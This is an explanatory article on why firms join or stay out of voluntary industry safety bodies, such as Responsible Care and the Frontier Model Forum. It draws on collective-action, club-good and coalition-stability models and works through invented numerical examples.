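# Membership and free-riding in industry safety bodies

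## What an industry safety body does and why its membership matters

An industry safety body is an organisation that companies found, and mainly run, to set or apply safety rules for their own industry. American chemical manufacturers created the Responsible Care programme within their trade association after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. US nuclear utilities have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and artificial intelligence developers have the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that dates from July 2023. Membership is usually voluntary, so firms that dislike the rules can stay out or leave, and the body's value depends a good deal on which firms belong to it.

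Researchers mostly study these bodies as a form of industry self-regulation. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed 23 consumer-protection schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), which uses the term for groups of firms that agree to follow rules they make themselves. Some groups write, monitor and enforce the rules alone, while others share this work with government, which the OECD calls co-regulation. Many schemes fall between the two.

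A regulator differs from all of these in the source of its power. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, by Prakash and Potoski, describes the usual pattern of twentieth-century pollution control: government set the limits, prescribed the equipment, inspected the plants and penalised violators. No factory could opt out. An industry body has only the authority its members give it, and Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a member facing punishment can therefore quit.

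Trade associations resemble safety bodies more closely, and sometimes house them. Lenox notes that the main job of many trade associations is lobbying, which means doing what their members want. Running a safety programme is different work, because the association has to discipline the same firms whose support it depends on.

A standards committee, finally, writes specifications, such as the physical qualities a product must have before anyone can sell or use it. It does not usually take responsibility for who follows them. The American toy industry's association wrote a toy-safety standard in 1976. A committee of ASTM International, a standards organisation, now revises it by consensus, and its members include consumer groups, doctors and government officials as well as manufacturers. According to the OECD, the standard became compulsory in 2012, when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission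 turned it into a rule. Nobody had to recruit toymakers, because the rule applied to all of them.

### What such a body can supply

An industry safety body can supply shared warnings, common rules, a reputation and joint restraint. Whether a firm has to join to benefit from each one depends on what kind of good it is.

Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that use does not deplete, such as a street lamp, which lights the pavement for everyone who walks by. A club good is a benefit that members share and outsiders can be excluded from. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, gives the example of a toll bridge. The barrier stops anyone who has not paid, but one more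 car does not hinder the other drivers unless there is a traffic jam.

Shared warnings are mostly a club good, because a body can send reports of near-accidents, design flaws or hostile actors to its members and exclude everyone else. *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which the Frontier Model Forum's member firms do this. Outsiders still get some of the benefit, since a plant that fixes a fault is also safer for its neighbours. But excluding non-members may keep a warning from the firm that most needs it.

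Once a safety body publishes its rulebook, the text is a public good, and any outsider can copy the useful parts for free. But an outsider cannot copy a recognised certificate of compliance, which is a club good.

Reputation can also be a public good or a club good. An industry's reputation is a public good among its firms, because nobody can stop a careless company from benefiting when the public trusts the industry. One firm's accident can easily damage it for all of them. Lenox recounts that after Bhopal, investors marked down other chemical companies as well as Union Carbide. He and his co-workers call this shared reputation a reputation commons. A label that only members can use is a club good, and Lenox suggests that leading firms may use one to reserve part of the commons for themselves. Potoski and Prakash add that each new member helps to advertise the label, so its value grows with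 membership until every firm carries it and it no longer distinguishes the careful ones.

Joint restraint means that firms agree to hold back from something profitable and dangerous. The resulting safety is a public good, so a firm outside the agreement benefits from the lower danger and also gains the business that members turn away. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the management scholar Andrew King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia who cut their own catch limits and ended up with healthier stocks and higher profits. This works as long as newcomers can't catch the fish that the others leave.

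A safety body depends on an exchange that involves both public and club goods. An ordinary club charges a fee and provides a club good in return. In the kind of club that Potoski and Prakash study, members produce a public good (cleaner air, in their cases) and receive a club good, the use of the brand. Complying with the rules is usually a greater burden for members than paying the subscription.

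### Free-riding from outside, shirking inside

Free-riding means staying outside the body and benefiting from others' safety efforts without sharing the cost. Shirking means joining the body and then not doing what its rules require. The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) applies "free riding" to any firm that benefits from another's actions without sharing the cost, and is concerned with firms that do this within programmes. Prakash and Potoski, however, treat joining and complying as separate decisions. Separate terms are useful in practice because free-riding and shirking have different remedies.

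Lenox crosses the two decisions and gets four types of firm.

| | Inside the body | Outside the body |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | Leader | Loner |
| Does not do it | Laggard (a shirker) | Free rider |

A loner, meaning a careful firm that stays outside the body, may have its own safety programme that membership would disrupt, or it may not want the public to associate it with less careful members. A body's membership list can therefore leave out some careful firms.

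A free rider saves the cost of compliance. If the scheme has persuaded the government not to regulate, the free rider also escapes regulation, and the OECD adds that some customers will wrongly assume it belongs to the scheme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that frontier AI developers will take less care than they should, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bore most of the losses. This prediction assumes that firms are rational and purely self-interested, and nobody has measured the effect. The same incentive explains why other members might give up too, and *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* starts from the possibility that free-riding and opportunism drive firms out until the institution collapses.

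The American Telephone Preference Service could not bind companies outside the association that ran it. From 1985, the Direct Marketing Association let people who did not want sales calls add their names to a list for free. The list covered calls from the association's members, and the association could punish only members for ignoring it. The OECD reports that the US government found the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties.

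Lenox recommends monitoring and expulsion to deal with laggards. Free riders are harder to deal with, since nobody can expel a firm that never joined and antitrust law limits how far members may act together against it. The remaining option is to make membership more valuable. Each remedy can worsen the other problem. An expelled firm becomes an outsider that is still in business but no longer bound by the body's rules, while a more valuable label attracts firms that want it without doing the work. The second problem is called adverse selection, in which a lax body tends to attract the firms with the worst records because they gain the most from its good name.

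The reason a firm shirks its obligations also matters. Potoski and Prakash give three explanations: it has calculated that it gains by cheating, it has never absorbed its peers' norms, or it lacks the staff and knowledge to comply. Expelling a small company for the third reason punishes it without making anyone safer.

### Four ways to count coverage

Coverage is the share of an industry that a body's rules bind. The OECD says a scheme's success depends on four things: its coverage, the strength of its commitments, how far participants keep them, and the consequences for those who don't. Coverage can be measured as a share of firms, of output or users, of capability (how many of the firms able to make the most dangerous product are members), or of total risk.

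These can differ widely. Suppose eight firms make an industrial explosive, and three of them can also make a concentrated grade that does far more damage if it goes off. Four of the firms belong to a safety body. "Harm per unit" is the expected accident damage from each unit of output, with the members' level set at 1. Multiplying it by output gives each firm's contribution to the industry's risk. The figures are invented.

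| Firm | Member | Output (%) | Makes concentrated grade | Harm per unit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 40 | yes | 1 | 40 |
| B | yes | 25 | yes | 1 | 25 |
| C | yes | 15 | no | 1 | 15 |
| D | yes | 10 | no | 1 | 10 |
| E | no | 4 | yes | 30 | 120 |
| F | no | 3 | no | 10 | 30 |
| G | no | 2 | no | 10 | 20 |
| H | no | 1 | no | 10 | 10 |

The body's members produce 90% of the industry's output, but they make up only half of its firms and account for only a third of its risk (90 parts out of 270). They include two of the three firms with the dangerous capability.

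If F, G and H all join, the body has seven of the eight firms and covers 96% of output, but still only 56% of the risk. If E joins instead, the body has five members and covers 94% of output and 78% of the risk. E adds more risk coverage than F, G and H combined, even though it has only 4% of the market.

Share of risk is the measure of coverage that matters most for safety, and it is the hardest to produce. It depends on the harm per unit column in the table, which nobody outside the firms is likely to know, and serious accidents may be too rare to reveal it. Output is much easier to find out. Coverage also depends on which firms are counted as part of the industry. Including twenty small resellers lowers coverage by firms from 50% to 14%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

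A safety body can cover most of an industry and still reduce harm only a little. Potoski and Prakash describe a trade-off in which stricter rules do more good per member but put off firms for which the rewards would not repay the cost. A lax body that covers 90% of an industry's risk and cuts that risk by a tenth removes 9% of the total, while a strict body that covers 40% and halves it removes 20%. A smaller membership can therefore achieve more, at least where harms simply add up. It looks much worse where one uncovered firm can cause a disaster for everybody, and the OECD says high coverage becomes more critical as the potential harm grows more serious. That is a judgement rather than a tested finding, as nobody had independently evaluated most of the OECD's 23 cases, and the set left out areas where self-regulation had failed.

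### Three levers over membership

A body can influence who belongs to it through its admission criteria, through exclusive benefits, and through sanctions that run up to expulsion.

Admission criteria decide who may apply, and they can be demanding. On its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum asks for evidence that a firm can build or deploy frontier models at scale, for safety reviews that may delay a release, and for at least three years of financial support. Strict criteria protect the membership label from firms with weak safety practices, but firms that don't meet them still operate in the same industry without following the rules. The OECD also warns that established firms can use accreditation to keep competitors out, so it may be hard to tell whether a firm was refused for safety or commercial reasons.

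An exclusive benefit is one that a firm gains only by being a member, such as threat reports or a recognised label. Governments can offer further benefits. Potoski and Prakash report that relief from regulation was an important reason for European firms to join the EU's environmental management scheme, while many US agencies cannot legally offer such relief. An association can also make its other benefits conditional on joining its safety programme, as the American chemical industry did when it required members of its trade association to agree to Responsible Care's codes. Firms also want assurance that the rules won't tighten as soon as they have paid to comply, and supermajority voting helps provide it. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, can change a standard only if two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters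 of all voting members approve.

Sanctions apply to firms that have already joined the body. King puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for a working programme, followed by impartial checks on compliance (often by third parties) and a forum for revising the rules. In practice, the checks have to come before the sanctions, because a body cannot punish violations it has not detected. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four settings for governing AI systems in use and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest, partly because a safety attestation means little without a trusted third party behind it. A consortium that set up its own independent auditors could earn a better rating.

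Expulsion is the heaviest penalty a voluntary body can impose on its own, and it deters a firm only to the extent that the firm values the benefits reserved for members. Some bodies therefore rely on the state for a heavier penalty. When a company ignores recommendations from the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising in the United States, the Division can refer the company to the Federal Trade Commission.

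### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows if firms face certain costs and benefits, for instance whether a group of members would hold together, but they cannot show that real firms face them. Laboratory experiments let researchers change a single rule, such as whether a group may expel people, and watch what players do, though players with small stakes are very different from companies with factories. Statistical studies follow real firms. Their great difficulty is that firms choose whether to join, so a gap between members and outsiders may have existed before the members joined. When Prakash and Potoski studied ISO 14001, a widely used environmental management standard, they had to ask how the members would have performed had they never joined. Case histories can trace how a body won over its last holdouts, or why it failed to, but there are few of them and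 several causes usually operate at once. The record of AI bodies is the most directly relevant to AI, but it is also the shortest. Court rulings and statutes settle what a body may lawfully do to a firm it wants to keep out or bring in, but not whether doing it would make anyone safer.

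## Models of why firms join or stay out

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argues that a rational, self-interested member of a large group will not contribute to a common benefit, even when the whole group agrees on the goal and the method. The benefit is a public good within the group, and one contribution makes almost no difference to the result. The argument covers groups of every kind. In an industry, it implies that firms can all want safer practice and still do nothing, so their praise for a planned safety body is weak evidence that they will join it.

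In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his own theory, Olson (2008) says that either of two conditions may be enough to make collective action possible. One is that the group is small. If ten identical firms share a benefit, each receives a tenth of what its own effort produces, which may still be more than the effort costs, whereas each of a million firms would receive only a millionth. Firms in a small group also visibly affect one another, so they have a reason to bargain. Olson's 1965 book makes the weaker claim that small groups often act voluntarily but usually stop before reaching the level that would be best for them jointly.

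The other condition is a selective incentive, meaning a reward or punishment that depends on whether the individual has contributed to the collective good. Trade unions often make membership a condition of employment. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer certification, referrals, insurance and access to professional journals. A safety body's exclusive benefits are selective incentives too, and so is a trade association's threat to expel companies that reject its safety codes. Olson thought that large lobbies attracted members through side services rather than successful lobbying. He also observed that established groups have more selective incentives to offer than newcomers. If that holds for safety bodies, incumbents will usually found them and young firms will usually start outside them.

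In Olson's theory, small firms can free-ride on large ones, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Suppose an accident anywhere in the industry would cost the largest firm so much that the firm would fund a safety programme alone. The smaller firms then have as much safety as they would have been willing to buy, so they contribute nothing. A large firm that pays most of a safety body's costs may therefore be acting in its own interest, and its contribution doesn't show that others will contribute too.

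It is less clear how well Olson's argument describes real companies. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), an article on why businesses engage in politics, reports poor empirical support for it in the field where it should work best. The theory explains why firms have an incentive to stay out, but it can't establish how many will act on it.

### How many members a club wants

Olson asked whether a group would act at all. The economist James Buchanan asked how many people should belong to it. Economists had mostly treated goods as either purely private, with one user, or purely public, with everyone as a user. In his model, Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, made the number of people sharing a good part of what determines its value to each of them, and also part of what determines its cost. For a member of a club, the best size satisfies

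$$\frac{u_N}{u_r}=\frac{f_N}{f_r}$$

where N is the number of members and r is money. The left side is what one more member is worth to an existing member, in money. The right side is how much one more member changes the existing member's bill. Both are normally negative, because a newcomer crowds the others but also lowers their dues. The club should stop growing when the extra crowding just cancels the saving.

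Buchanan's example was a swimming pool that costs more than any one person would pay for private use. For an invented example closer to industry, suppose a shared testing laboratory costs 100 a year to run, and each member adds 1 to every member's annual cost by lengthening the queues. With n members, each bears 100/n in dues and n in delay costs. The total per member is 25 with five members, 20 with ten and 25 with twenty. Ten is the best size, because an eleventh member would save the others about 0.9 each in dues but add 1 to each one's delay costs. A larger laboratory would shorten the queues but cost more, so Buchanan solves for the size of the facility and the size of the membership together, as Essential Scholars (2023) explains.

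A club that provides a purely public good has no best size, because another member takes nothing away from the rest and might help to pay. Buchanan concludes that even a club including everybody is too small.

This creates a difficulty for a body that supplies both kinds of good. Its members may want to share the laboratory or confidential accident reports with only a few firms, since every new recipient of the reports might leak them, but for the safety of the whole industry they should want every firm to join. If existing members control admission, they may stop admitting firms while much of the industry is still outside, even if they have no wish to harm competitors. The body could restrict the services that suffer from crowding to a small group and open membership for the safety rules to all firms. That would make joining less attractive, though, because the restricted services are the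 ones outsiders can't get elsewhere.

### When a coalition holds together

A theory of safety bodies also has to explain why members stay, since a firm that leaves still benefits from the safety the remaining members provide.

Economists first solved this problem for cartels, groups of firms that produce less in order to raise prices. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit. The remaining firms take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. In this model, outsiders always earn more than members because they get the same high price without cutting their output. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who had noticed the same thing about mergers, where other firms give the promoter "almost every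 encouragement, in fact, except participation".

It would seem that every cartel must fall apart. d'Aspremont and colleagues show that this is wrong when the number of firms is finite, because a departing member changes the price. Write M(k) for the profit of each member when the group has k members, and O(k) for the profit of each outsider. A coalition is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: O(k − 1) ≤ M(k). A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a group with one member fewer, and gains nothing by it.
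- External stability: M(k + 1) ≤ O(k). An outsider that joins becomes a member of a group with one member more, and gains nothing by it.

A stable cartel always exists in the model when the number of firms is finite. The proof constructs one by starting with a single firm and adding another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. Each resulting group is internally stable, because the last firm to join was better off joining. The process stops when no outsider wants to join or no outsiders remain. The argument fails with infinitely many tiny firms, because one firm's departure doesn't affect the price, so every member prefers to leave.

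Stable coalitions may be very small. In the paper's worked example, with a straight-line demand curve and rising costs, the stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. Putting ten firms into the example's equations gives each of the three members profits about 2.3% above the competitive level, while each of the seven outsiders gains about twice as much, 4.7%. The paper leaves open whether the share of firms in a stable cartel always shrinks as an industry grows. It concludes that what matters is how much difference one firm's entry or exit makes.

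Agreements between countries have a similar structure, since no outside authority can force a country to join or stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled them in two ways. The first model solves for the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories together. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements achieve little more than the countries would separately.

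In the simple model of identical countries in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), the only stable groups have two or three members, a result Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox. Each country acting alone would set a carbon price that reflects only the damage to itself. With ten equal countries, that is a tenth of the price that would be best for the world. If they form five pairs, the price doubles to a fifth of the best level, and the process ends there. A larger group would set a higher price because it would take account of harm to more countries, but that price would also be further above what any member would choose alone. Leaving would therefore save a member more, and it would still benefit from the remaining members' emissions cuts. By the same reasoning, a safety body that tightens its rules with each new member makes leaving more attractive as it grows.

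### Eight firms and one safety rule

Eight identical firms and a single rule are enough to work through the whole argument. A firm that adopts the rule pays *c* = 2.5. Adoption gives every firm in the industry, including the adopter, a benefit of *b* = 1, because a safer plant lowers the chance of an accident that damages them all. No firm adopts alone, since it would pay 2.5 and gain only 1.

Now suppose some of the firms can form a body whose members all adopt the rule if doing so benefits them. If k members adopt it, each member nets k − 2.5 and each outsider receives k. Two members would each net −0.5, so they would not adopt the rule. Three would each net 0.5, so three is the smallest number of members that would adopt it.

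| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 38.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | none left | 44 |

Comparing a member's figure with the outsider's figure one row higher shows whether a group is internally stable. A member of the group of three nets 0.5. If it leaves, the other two stop as well and it gets 0, so it stays. A member of a group of four nets 1.5 but would get 3 by leaving, because the other three would carry on. The group of four therefore shrinks to three, and every larger group loses members in the same way. The group of three is also externally stable, because an outsider gets 3 and would net only 1.5 by joining.

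So the stable coalition has three members, who net 0.5 each, while the five outsiders get 3 each, for an industry total of 16.5. If all eight firms joined, each would net 5.5, more than even the outsiders get now, and the total would be 44. But no outsider will join on its own, because it would pay 2.5 and get back 1, a loss of 1.5, even though the other seven firms would gain 7 in total.

A body with no members, or only one, is also technically stable, because a single firm that joins it still achieves nothing. Three firms have to join at the same time to get the body started. Individual decisions may not produce even this small coalition, so somebody may have to convene the founders.

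The size of the stable coalition depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, not on the size of the industry. Three is the smallest number of members whose combined benefit covers the cost to each. With eighty identical firms instead of eight, the stable coalition would still have three members, and the share of firms covered would drop from 38% to under 4%. A more expensive rule has a larger stable coalition. If the rule cost 4.5, five firms would be needed to make it worthwhile and five would stay, again netting 0.5 each. A large membership may therefore reflect an expensive rule and doesn't necessarily mean that members gain much.

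### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

Suppose the body now gives each complying member an exclusive benefit worth *e*, such as a label that customers value, and each outsider suffers a penalty *t*, such as lost orders. Both apply only while the body is active. With all eight firms inside, each nets 8 − 2.5 + *e*. A firm that leaves still benefits from the other seven and nets 7 − *t*. Everyone stays if

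8*b* − *c* + *e* ≥ 7*b* − *t*, which simplifies to *e* + *t* ≥ *c* − *b* = 1.5.

The reward and the penalty together have to cover the part of the cost that a firm doesn't get back from its own adoption. That amount, 1.5, can come from a label, a penalty or both. It doesn't depend on how many other firms have joined, provided they would continue without this firm.

A reward that is too small can make matters worse. Let *e* = 0.6 and *t* = 0. Two members now net 2 − 2.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 each, so a body of two is worth running. Without the reward, a group of three held together because the other two would have stopped if one had left. With the reward, the other two continue, so a member who nets 1.1 in a group of three can leave and collect 2. The stable coalition shrinks to two, and the industry's total drops from 16.5 to 12.2, even with the label's value included.

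By contrast, a weak penalty (*t* = 0.6, with no label) leaves the coalition at three, because a pair still can't break even. Each outsider is 0.6 worse off, but none joins.

| Exclusive benefit *e* | Penalty *t* | Stable active coalition | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 12.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 13.5 |
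| 1.5 | 0 | 8 | 7 | none left | 56 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 8 | 5.5 | none left | 44 |

The last two rows assume that a firm joins when it is indifferent. They also differ in how the body begins, which the table doesn't show. A label worth 1.5 is enough to make even the first firm adopt the rule. A penalty has no effect until three firms have set up a working body, so it can only bring in the remaining firms.

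Membership in a safety body may not rise steadily as the benefits of joining increase. A founder who adds a modest benefit and sees no growth might conclude that benefits don't work, when a slightly larger one could reach the threshold at which more firms join. But the jump from two members to eight depends on all the firms being alike. If their costs differed, some would join at a lower level of benefit than others.

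Nordhaus tested penalties in a more detailed model, with fifteen regions of the world and estimates of their emissions, climate damage and trade. Members of his proposed club commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

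His example of the United States shows how a tariff changes the decision. The carbon price is $25 a ton and the other high-income countries are already members. Without a tariff, joining costs the United States $11.9 billion a year in emission cuts and reduces its climate damage by $10.7 billion, a net loss of $1.2 billion. Staying out gains it $7.0 billion, mainly from other countries' efforts, so joining is $8.2 billion worse. A 4% tariff gives the United States a trade gain of $36.7 billion as a member and a trade loss of $15.6 billion as an outsider. These are *e* and *t* in the notation of the eight firms. Together they exceed the $8.2 billion gap, making joining better by $44.1 billion.

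Penalties worked less well in Nordhaus's model when the target carbon price was higher. A 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation at $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region at $100. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one. Most countries preferred to accept the tariff, and because few were members, few were charging it. A penalty that members impose gets weaker as more stay out, so it is least useful to a strict body that is still small.

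The burden of joining also varied between countries. Canada joined in 88% of the cases with a tariff and South Africa in only 45%, because South Africa's economy emits far more carbon for its size. The participants hardest to recruit were among those whose production most needed to change. A safety body may have the same problem with a firm whose old plants are both dangerous and expensive to repair.

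In Nordhaus's model, member countries gain from imposing small tariffs on outsiders, so they have no reason to go easy on them. Most sanctions lack this property. He assumes, however, that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wants international trade law changed to forbid retaliation. Companies have no close equivalent to these tariffs. A manufacturer that refuses to supply an outsider loses a sale, so each manufacturer would prefer that a competitor do it instead. Penalties from customers, insurers or governments avoid this problem because members don't bear the loss, but the body's coverage then depends on decisions it doesn't control.

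Paying outsiders to join is a gentler approach, but it leaves members with a reason to quit. In the eight-firm example, the three members could each pay a fourth firm 0.5 to cover its loss of 1.5 from joining. Each payer's gain would still rise from 0.5 to 1, but any of them could get 3 by leaving while the others stayed. Nordhaus also finds that when members can divide gains freely, whatever the division, some of them can propose another that suits them better. If three regions share a surplus of 300 equally, for example, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

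### Making every firm decisive

A minimum participation clause delays obligations until a stated number or share of firms has joined. Suppose the eight firms agree that the safety rule binds nobody until all eight have signed. If seven have signed, the last firm can no longer benefit from the others' efforts without signing too. It gets 5.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. Every other firm is in the same position, so all eight sign, even without a label or a penalty.

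Each member of the coalition of three stays for the same reason, which is that the others would stop if it left. The clause is meant to create the same incentive in a larger group.

However, the threat behind the clause isn't credible. If the eighth firm refuses to join, the other seven can each net 4.5 by waiving the clause and going ahead, or nothing by honouring it. The eighth firm can work this out in advance, so it refuses and ends up with 7. A seventh firm can then reason the same way about the remaining six, who would each net 3.5 by continuing. Firms keep dropping out until three remain. If one of those three left, the other two would lose by going on, so their threat to stop is credible.

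Nordhaus makes the same point about agreements that dissolve when one country breaks them. This punishment also hurts the countries that impose it, and he thinks it can sustain cooperation among only a few countries.

Treaties often include minimum participation clauses. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries that would like to free-ride accept this constraint. They model treaty-making as a three-stage game in which countries set the minimum and decide whether to sign. In the model, some of the countries form a coalition, and the clause keeps it stable. In an earlier version of the paper, they argue that this explains why all the parties to a negotiation often accept a minimum even when some don't plan to sign.

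The eight firms show how that could happen. With no clause, three firms form a coalition and each outsider gets 3. With a clause that requires seven members, the firm that expects to remain outside would get 7, so it votes for a rule that will bind everyone else. The seven members net 4.5 each, which is more than they would get in any smaller coalition or as outsiders to the group of three. All eight firms therefore prefer the clause, but one firm still remains outside, which matters a good deal if that firm is the most dangerous.

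All of this assumes that the members keep their promise not to start early. Putting the promise in a treaty or contract that is hard to amend could make it more believable, and so could competition. If a single outsider took so much business from the seven that complying cost each of them more than 7, they would be better off stopping, and the outsider would have to take their threat to stop seriously. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause, but that researchers know little about how well these clauses promote cooperation. The paper therefore studies them in laboratory experiments.

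### Where the conclusions depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that the eight firms are identical, know one another's costs, decide once and do what they promise. It also assumes that each adoption adds the same amount of safety, which excludes weakest-link goods, where the least careful participant determines the overall level. Only some of the results hold without these assumptions.

When firms differ, the condition for full membership must hold for each one separately. Seven firms may face a cost of 2.5 while the eighth, with older equipment, faces 6. Rewards and penalties worth 1.5 bring in the seven, but the eighth needs 5. The body could raise the reward for everybody, which may be expensive, or make a special arrangement for the eighth firm, which the other seven will resent. A clause requiring unanimity also becomes risky. If the eighth firm's cost were 9, it would lose by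 joining even if all the others did, and its refusal would block a body that the other seven wanted. The claim that a single threshold brings in the whole industry therefore fails when firms differ, though firms still have an incentive to stay out.

Uncertainty about other members' costs could break up the small coalition of three. Its members stay because each is sure that leaving would end the arrangement. Suppose one member suspects that the other two have lower costs than they admit and would continue without it. Staying is worth 0.5, and leaving is worth 2 if the member is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it should leave if it thinks the chance of being right is above one in four. A member in this position would also want its partners to believe that it is close to quitting, so its statements about its own costs may be unreliable.

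Repeated decisions can make firms more likely to stay, because firms that meet year after year can punish a departure by suspending the rule for a while. A firm that leaves the full body of eight gains 1.5 a year while the others continue, but loses 5.5 in each year of suspension. If firms care enough about later years, all eight can stay without any label or penalty. The loyal firms also lose 4.5 in each year of suspension, so they will be tempted to forgive the offender and start again. Barrett's second model accounts for this by allowing only punishments that the countries would not later agree to cancel, but his pessimistic result concerns agreements among many countries. The single-decision model is therefore probably too pessimistic about an industry with a handful of firms that expect to deal with one another for decades.

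The assumption that matters most in practice is that members comply. In the cartel model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, a firm either follows the group's plan completely or stays outside. Real members can join and then ignore the rules. If one of the eight does this and nobody notices, it saves 2.5, loses the benefit of 1 from its own adoption, and keeps the label, so it gains 1.5 however valuable the label is. Raising *e* therefore brings more firms into the body without giving them a reason to follow its rules.

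Inspection and expulsion can deter shirking. Suppose inspectors catch a shirker with probability *q*, and the expelled firm loses *e* and suffers *t*. Complying is the better choice if *q*(*e* + *t*) ≥ 1.5. Benefits and penalties worth exactly 1.5 in total are enough to make firms join, but members will comply only if inspectors catch every violation. If inspectors catch half, the total must be at least 3.

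## Models of what a missing member costs

In the eight-firm example the firms were interchangeable, so it didn't matter which ones stayed out. In a real industry it can matter a great deal, partly because of how the firms' efforts combine.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can produce a public good. If $x_i$ is the effort of firm *i* and *X* is the amount of the good that all the firms get, they are:

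- Sum: $X = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$
- Weakest link: $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$
- Best shot: $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's defences to illustrate three kinds of public good. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the wall is a total-effort good. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, it is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a best-shot good.

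Suppose four firms make efforts of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and one of them then adds 4 more.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original efforts | 24 | 2 | 9 |
| The least careful firm adds 4 | 28 | 6 | 9 |
| The most careful firm adds 4 | 28 | 2 | 13 |

With a sum, it doesn't matter which firm does the extra work. With a best-shot good, the industry needs only the firm with the best result. With a weakest-link good, one careless outsider can make all the members' extra work useless.

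Safety research is close to best shot, because once one laboratory publishes a reliable test for a dangerous flaw, the others don't have to develop their own. Reports of near-accidents are closer to a sum, since each firm's reports add to the record. Protecting a dangerous capability from theft is close to weakest link, because if several firms hold the same design, a thief can steal it from the one with the worst security. A body can therefore have enough members for research and still be nearly useless for preventing theft.

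Many activities fall somewhere in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, covers the range between sum and weakest link by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight:

$$X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

If every weight is 1, this is the sum model. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, this is the weakest-link model. Theft probably belongs between the two when thieves don't know which firm is easiest to rob and sometimes attack a better-defended one. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the four firms' original efforts give 6.75. An extra 4 from the least careful firm raises that to 10.75, while an extra 4 from the most careful firm adds nothing.

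### When the least careful firm sets the level

A missing member can do the most damage with a weakest-link good, but firms also have less reason to stay out. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook game in which two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 only if both do. If both contribute, each nets 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gets nothing, so neither can gain by free-riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their experiments supported this.

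The players still have a coordination problem, because contributing nothing is also stable if each expects the other to do the same. The problem gets harder with more firms. In the two-player game, contributing is worthwhile if the other player is more than 50% likely to contribute. With eight firms and the same payoffs, a firm that thinks each of the other seven will independently contribute with probability *q* has an expected net payoff from contributing of 2*q*⁷ − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above about 91%. A safety body can help by giving its members good evidence about one another, even if it offers no reward. Varian shows that if the players act in turn and can see what earlier players did, they reach the highest of the possible stable levels. This is an argument for careful firms to commit early and publicly.

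In Varian's model of a weakest-link system, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the highest stable level of effort, which may still be low. If all the participants are identical, self-interest produces the best level for the group, however many there are. If they value safety equally but their costs differ, the highest cost determines the level they reach, while the best level for the group depends on the average cost. Adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include somebody with a higher cost. It makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable, because a larger group is also likely to include somebody with a lower cost.

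So careful firms may gain more by paying for a struggling firm's security than by improving their own. Expelling that firm would not reduce theft unless the firm also stopped making the product.

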